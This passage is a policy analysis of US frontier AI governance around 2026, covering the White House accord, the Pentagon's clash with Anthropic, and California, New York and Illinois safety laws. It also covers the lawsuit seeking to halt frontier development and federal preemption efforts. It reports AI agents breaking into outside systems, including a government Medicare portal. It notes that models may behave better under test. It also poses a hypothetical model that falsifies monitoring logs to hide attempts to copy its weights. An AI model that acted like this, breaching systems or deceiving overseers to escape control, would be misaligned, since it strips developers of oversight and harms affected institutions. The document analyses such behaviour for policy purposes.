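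Checking whether a model has hidden aims is a harder problem than getting access to it. Nobody can yet do this as reliably as an accountant can count cash, and a model may behave better than usual when it picks up signs of a test. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. If an auditor under the accord finds that the controls do not work, that will be strong evidence of a problem, but a clean report will be much weaker evidence that the models are safe.

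METR published its criticism, so readers can use it to judge Anthropic's claims. The accord includes no promise to publish audits, so a critical report could go to a board committee and never become public.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The federal government buys a lot of AI, and as a customer it can set terms that a president could not impose on a company by order. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Officials could in principle refuse to buy any model that has not gone through the NSA's tests, but the June order does not make testing a condition of purchase.

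The most forceful use of this power so far was against Anthropic, which sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that it should be able to use the technology as needed, so long as it obeyed the law. When they could not agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Jackson, Freifeld and Ljunggren, writing for Reuters, called this an "extraordinary rebuke" of a company the Pentagon had relied on, including for operations in Iran.

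Laws on supply-chain risk let agencies exclude suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. They are aimed mainly at spies and hostile governments. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic was that it asked for conditions in a contract, and the Pentagon could have resolved that by buying from another company.

The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon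 case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The two designations rest on different laws, so both rulings can stand at once. Anthropic can be the victim of illegal retaliation under one law and lawfully designated a security risk under the other. The full appeals court or the Supreme Court may have to reconcile the rulings.

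The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because almost any developer that runs or updates its own model can influence how the model behaves. The accord also relies on that ability, since it requires the same companies to monitor their models in use and keep the models out of systems they should not enter. Military commanders have good reason to worry about a supplier that could change or withdraw a tool during a war. But if courts treat a developer's control as a danger in itself, companies that sell to the military will have a reason to give up some of the control that the White House has just asked them to strengthen.

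The dispute also makes it harder for companies to refuse to take part in the voluntary schemes. A company deciding whether to give the NSA early access knows that the government has shut one American developer out of military business and later used export controls to take the same developer's models offline. This very likely makes companies more cooperative, but it may also make them less willing to tell officials that a particular use of their models is unsafe.

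### Whether the companies can police themselves

The administration's main argument is that binding rules would slow an industry that the United States leads. Trump wrote in the June order that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". After the accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, added a commercial argument: "Safety is how trust is earned." Basu (2026) quotes all three men in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

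This argument has some merit. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, and they can change a control in an afternoon, while an agency may need a year to change a rule. The accord produced a deadline for hiring outside auditors within about ten weeks, though none for finishing an audit. Congress has tried for several years and passed nothing comparable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, although he thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents without any federal duty to do so.

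Critics can reply by citing events from 2026. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is a problem for the accord's second layer, because a checking team achieves little if executives can ignore it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

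The critics can also point to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife made in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI. The donation does not prove that the administration gave anything in return, but it makes it harder to trust the administration as the only judge of whether OpenAI has kept its word.

Huang's argument works best where the people who get hurt are customers. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will complain and may switch to a competitor. But an OpenAI agent could get into the Australian government's Medicare portal whether or not the government was a customer, and the government could not complain for about three months because it did not know. Market pressure is weaker still against a catastrophe that has not happened yet, since a company that spends less on preventing one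 can release its products sooner and look just as safe until one happens.

Self-policing therefore seems reasonable as a first step but inadequate as a permanent arrangement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and some members of Congress already have bills that would require outside audits.

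## State laws on frontier AI developers

California law already requires some of what companies have only promised to do under the White House accord. Since 1 January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety plan, follow it, and tell the state about certain serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed laws that copy much of California's text, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws lets officials stop a release because a model is dangerous. California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

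### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brice wrote in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) that the bill would have set a de facto national standard. Technology companies lobbied hard against it.

The vetoed California bill would have required developers to test their models, write protocols for preventing catastrophes, send their safety plans to the state attorney general, and keep the ability to switch off any model they directly controlled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have required yearly outside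 audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

Wiener softened the bill in August 2024 on advice from the industry. He dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante. The bill still included a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the work. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate 30 to 9.

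Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" (quoted in Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

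Senator Scott Wiener's office fairly complained in a statement that the message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. Newsom's point about high-risk settings makes sense for harms such as a biased loan decision, where the danger depends on what a bank does with the software. It makes less sense for catastrophes, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it for a low-risk use such as homework help.

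After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out their recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented it as a law that would boost innovation and protect public safety.

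### Whom SB 53 covers, and which risks

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue yet is therefore not a large developer, regardless of what models it is training.

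Newsom rejected SB 1047 partly because it covered only big, expensive models, but he later signed SB 53, which has much the same limit and adds a revenue test. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions.

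The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
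- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information that people can readily find elsewhere, or from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up through thousands of small frauds.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website describing how it handles ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds if they could, when it brings in outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that one of them evades oversight.

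The developer writes the framework and chooses the thresholds, but must then comply with them. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can include this information in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text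 for five years.

A company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report for it, because the act defines a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. However, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

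Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This may turn out to be one of the more useful clauses, because a company has many commercial reasons to describe its model as safer than its own staff believe it is.

### Incidents, employees and fines

The act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

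Four kinds of event qualify. The first is theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

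SB 53 requires developers to report only a few kinds of incidents. For example, if a foreign government steals a frontier model's weights and does nothing visible with them, the law does not require the developer to report the theft.

Developers may not prevent or punish reports by a "covered employee" to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to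 rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The penalties are up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish the basic transparency report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do either.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model it judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

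Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, which replaced the whole text with one close to California's and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also defined large developers by revenue instead of computing.

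The table compares SB 53 with the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
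| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | The same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
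| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Registration | None | A statement of ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First public summary of incidents | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 |

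The registration rule is the closest either law comes to requiring a licence, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, but doesn't address whether the model is safe. Failure to file has its own fine of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

New York's most important addition may be the power to make rules. The new office can adopt regulations to carry out the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as providing information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53. New York could therefore make its requirements noticeably stricter without another vote in the legislature.

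### Illinois adds outside audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act's definitions and most of its duties match California's. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports matches New York's, as do its maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to register.

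Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, registration begins on 1 January 2027. The framework requirement and yearly audits start on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later gets 90 days before it has to hire an auditor.

The Illinois rules settle several matters that the White House accord leaves open. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no notes. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and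 a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

An auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. This is easier than checking whether a model is safe, which METR could not do with confidence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, but it means a developer can pass by making modest promises and keeping them. The developer may also redact the audit report even when the attorney general asks for it, which seems hard to justify because the attorney general is supposed to enforce the act.

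In May 2026, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law that includes protections for whistleblowers on frontier models, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026).

### One incident in three states

Suppose a developer had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the model operates in all three states. The developer is a large frontier developer in each state because it used three times the threshold amount of computing and had four times the threshold revenue.

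At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the company's engineers discover that the model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. The model was doing ordinary work inside the company at the time, and the false logs concealed its attempts to copy its weights to an outside server. Nobody has been hurt.

The company first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. Deceiving the developer counts only if the behaviour also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue at length about that phrase. Here the engineers immediately agree that the attempts to copy the weights meet the test.

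- **New York:** the company must report to the office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March.
- **Illinois:** it has the same 72 hours, but must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.
- **California:** it has until 16 March to report to the Office of Emergency Services.

All three states require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description, so the company can send nearly the same report to each. The 72-hour deadline will probably make California's 15-day deadline irrelevant for any company that operates in all three states. If the engineers found that the model was about to cause a death, the company would have to alert an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

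The incident may lead to other duties. If the company rewrites its framework in response, California and New York require it to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. It must publish a new transparency report if it releases a substantially modified version of the model. If it reassesses the risk, its next summary on internal use should also reflect the incident.

None of the acts lets the officials who read the incident report order a shutdown, so the model can keep running in the meantime. The acts also don't require the company to tell its customers. The public may eventually see the incident as part of an anonymous total, in California's report for 2028 or in the reports from New York and Illinois.

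If the company reports nothing and these are its first violations, the fines for the missing reports could reach $3 million across the three states, an amount it earns in about 13 hours. If the engineers had made their discovery on 7 December 2026, only California's law would have applied, and the report would have been due by 22 December.

### What the laws have produced

New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, so any results so far come from California. The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but California's act exempts incident reports, internal-risk summaries and whistleblower reports from public-records requests. The first official figures on incidents, which will be anonymous and combined, are due from 1 January 2027. A low number could mean that little went wrong, that companies read the definition of an incident narrowly or that they failed to report.

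In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently or in enough detail. The main change is that a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. This is an improvement on the federal accord, even if the sum is small for companies of this size.

An early dispute showed how hard such promises may be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI said it had complied, and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently over long periods. The dispute was over what OpenAI had meant by a sentence in its framework. Violations are much harder to prove when commitments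 are vague, so SB 53 gives developers some reason to write vague ones. To counteract this, the attorney general would have to challenge thin frameworks as noncompliant.

A developer can also loosen its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish the change and a justification, which may be embarrassing. If a new model exceeds a threshold the company set earlier, the company can raise the threshold and release the model, as long as its framework still covers the required subjects.

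The events of 2026 make the incident definition look even weaker. An agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal without injuring anyone probably did not cause a critical safety incident under California's definition. The loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The break-in might have qualified if the agent had deceived OpenAI to evade monitoring in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The law can therefore exclude the kind of near miss that regulators in other industries use to prevent accidents. Airlines in the United States, for instance, have to report certain serious incidents even when nobody is hurt.

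Supporters can reply that disclosure is useful even without the power to block releases. Outside researchers can compare a company's framework with its conduct, and employees can report a breach with some legal protection. The laws in California, New York and Illinois may also influence what developers do elsewhere, since a company is unlikely to write separate safety frameworks for other states. State lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's people but 40 percent of its AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois.

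These are good arguments for having the laws, but the objection remains that a developer can disclose an unacceptable risk, follow every step in its framework and release the model anyway. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would both have prohibited at least some of those releases.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, a step the legislature had not taken (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

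The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law rather than a statute specific to AI. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts order a company to stop them. The complaint lists five practices that the groups consider unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). These practices include developing superintelligence and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems.

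The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its evidence from the defendants' own statements. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs argue that these statements, together with the year's break-ins by AI agents, show that the companies know they cannot control what they are building.

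The statements are strong evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but weaker evidence that developing a model breaks the law, because a very risky business can still be legal. The groups will have to identify a law the companies are violating or persuade a judge that the risk itself makes the practice unfair.

They also have to show that they were entitled to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show when the main harm is a catastrophe that has not happened. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling helps them by letting an organization count as a loss the resources it diverted to respond to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit.

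The companies can argue that California's legislature considered frontier AI in SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban. California courts do not allow Unfair Competition Law claims against conduct that another statute expressly permits, but SB 53 does not expressly permit anyone to build a frontier model, and it leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. The companies' better argument is probably that a judge should not decide national economic policy by halting an industry. A court therefore seems unlikely to order a complete halt, though it might more readily restrain a particular practice that broke an existing law.

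As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. If the companies' first attempts to have the case dismissed fail, the groups can demand internal documents about risks and incidents, including material that SB 53 lets developers keep from the public.

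## Federal lawsuits and funding conditions aimed at state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws, on 11 December 2025, about ten weeks after California enacted SB 53. The Justice Department has since supported Elon Musk's xAI in lawsuits against Colorado over its law on discrimination and against Minnesota over its law on fake nude images, neither of which concerns catastrophic risk.

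### What Trump ordered

Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), begins with his objections to state laws. He argued that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, "particularly for start-ups", that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that state laws sometimes regulate conduct beyond state borders. He singled out only Colorado's law. The point about start-ups is a poor objection to SB 53, because that law's main duties apply only to large developers.

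The order gave these tasks to federal officials:

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and refer some of them to the task force | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
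| All agencies | Consider attaching similar conditions to other grants | None |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce's list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices displaces state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
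| Two White House advisers | Draft a proposal for Congress | None |

Trump said the proposal for Congress should spare otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing infrastructure and data centres (apart from general permitting reforms), and on the state's own purchases of AI. The advisers could add other subjects. The named exceptions do not include laws on catastrophic risk. The exceptions limit only the proposal to Congress, though some readers thought they protected those laws from the whole order. The Justice Department may still challenge a child-safety law, and Commerce may still list one.

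### What the agencies did with it

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January, a day before the deadline, in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). She or someone she designates chairs it, and its members come from offices including the Civil Division and the Office of the Solicitor General, which argues for the government in the Supreme Court. The memo repeats the order's grounds for challenging state laws: that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that federal regulations preempt them, or that they are "otherwise unlawful".

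Several other parts of the order depend on Commerce's list. The list had to include laws that make models alter their "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Officials could easily put SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in the second group. Listing either law would expose the state to the funding conditions and perhaps a lawsuit, but the law would remain binding. It is uncertain how far Commerce and the FCC have carried out their parts of the order.

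An FCC standard would threaten the state frontier laws most directly, since those laws mostly require reporting and disclosure. But the FCC has no clear authority over AI development, and an agency that cannot regulate a subject generally cannot stop states from regulating it. In 2019, a federal appeals court applied this principle to net neutrality, the idea that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The FCC had repealed most of its own net neutrality rules and tried to bar states from writing theirs, and the court struck down that ban because the FCC had no authority for it. California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge in another appeals court.

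On 1 July 2026, 16 weeks late, the FTC released a nine-page draft policy statement that its commissioners had approved by 2 votes to 0 (PPC Land, 2026). In the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that users expect a model to answer accurately, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal deceives them. The FTC says this applies even when the company is trying to comply with a state law, and uses Colorado's as its example.

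The FTC also conceded that a company might avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about its model's aims. This makes preemption hard to argue, because if a company can follow Colorado's law and tell its users so, it can obey both the state and the federal government.

EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that obeying a consumer-protection law is not deception. EFF (2026), which campaigns for civil liberties online, added that the FTC would be judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that this would itself violate the First Amendment. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads the law, and courts could disagree. The theory also has little to do with SB 53, which doesn't require developers to change a model's outputs.

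### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024. The act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or an apartment. It required developers of these systems, and businesses using them, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintentional discrimination, such as when a hiring tool rejects far more women than men because it penalizes gaps in employment. Legislators had already postponed the act once, to 30 June 2026.

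On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in Denver. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the suit challenges the act's constitutionality. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that free speech was central to the suit.

The Justice Department intervened on 24 April with its own complaint, the administration's first move in court against a state AI law. The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts government discrimination, rather than on interstate commerce or preemption, the two grounds named in Trump's order. A 1964 civil-rights statute lets the attorney general join private suits over equal protection, which may explain the choice.

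The Justice Department argued that a company can prevent unintended differences between groups only by treating people differently according to race or sex, so the state was in effect ordering companies to discriminate. The department also objected to the act's exemption for some discrimination meant to promote diversity, arguing that the state was permitting discrimination it favored.

The first argument has some support. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, after the city threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black ones. But federal employment law has restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects since 1971, and the Court accepted a similar rule for housing in 2015. A company can often comply without sorting anyone by race, for example by no longer penalizing gaps in employment if they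 are poor predictors of job performance. The exemption for diversity was probably the weaker part of Colorado's act, since the Court has become very sceptical of racial preferences.

Before any court had ruled on the dispute, xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines and cancel a hearing, because the legislature might replace or amend the act. A magistrate judge agreed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. He barred the state from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The pause therefore has no fixed end date.

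Colorado repealed SB 24-205 on 14 May and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The new act focuses less on the technology and more on how it affects people, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The revision did not satisfy the administration, and the FTC criticized the new act seven weeks later.

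By early October the suit was still pending and enforcement suspended, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Weiser's office had scheduled a hearing for 26 October on detailed rules under the new act.

The administration can fairly claim to have helped keep a major state AI law from taking effect, even though it did not win a court ruling. It is unclear how much it contributed to the repeal, because Colorado's legislators were already unhappy with the act before Trump's order, which is why they postponed it. The lawsuit may have affected the timing of the repeal more than the result.

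The equal-protection argument doesn't work against SB 53, because a developer can publish a safety plan or report a stolen model without treating people differently by race or sex.

### Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

Minnesota's law bars websites, apps and software makers from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. Penalties can reach $500,000. Of the 198 legislators who voted on the law, only one opposed it (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech too broadly.

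The Justice Department was more cautious in Minnesota than in Colorado. On 18 August it filed a statement that supported xAI's challenge but took no position on whether the judge should block the law while the case proceeds. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota says it passed the law partly to stop AI products from generating child sexual abuse material. The department therefore backed a challenge to what is partly a child-safety law, the kind Trump had told his advisers to leave alone in their proposal to Congress.

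Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited almost three months after the law's enactment to sue, which suggested that it did not fear immediate harm. He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, according to the lawyer Pamela Chestek's page *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch.

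Four weeks after his decision, on 2 October, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is a practical win for xAI, but it doesn't show what the appeals judges think of the First Amendment argument.

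### Preemption without a federal statute

It is unclear whether anyone has sued over California's SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Justice Department's filings in Colorado and Minnesota concern neither law, but the law firm Manatt named SB 53 as a likely target in *The Coming AI Preemption War*. Manatt calls the administration's legal theories "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application". Some of these theories are much more fragile than others when applied to laws like SB 53.

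Preemption is probably the weakest legal ground for challenging SB 53, because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety that could displace it. Trump's voluntary testing scheme does not displace it either, since a company can publish a safety plan in California and still give the National Security Agency early access to its models. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state law is preempted because it upsets the enforcement priorities of federal officials. A presidential policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation looks like such a priority.

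The administration's best precedent involves a 1999 California disclosure law that ordered insurers to publish information about policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. Presidents had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France to settle claims on such policies through other channels, and in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that California's law interfered with that foreign policy. The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 similarly interferes with a race against China.

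That argument would extend the case well beyond its facts. The United States has no comparable agreement with another country about AI safety plans, and almost any state law that costs a large company money could be said to weaken America against its rivals. In 2008 the Court also refused to let President George W. Bush override Texas's criminal procedure with a memorandum, even though he was trying to carry out an international court's ruling.

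### Interstate commerce after the pork case

The administration also complains about laws that reach across state borders, and SB 53 does affect companies outside California. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Californians import nearly all their pork, so the ban mostly affected farmers in other states, who had no vote in California.

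The farmers also argued that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed its benefits to Californians. They lost this argument too, but only by 5 to 4, and the five justices in the majority did not agree on why. Most of the Court kept the balancing test, so a challenger to SB 53 could still use it with good enough evidence of the burden.

I would expect that evidence to be hard to find.

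SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, and several of the companies it affects most, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are headquartered in California. Complying mainly requires staff time to write documents and reports, which costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

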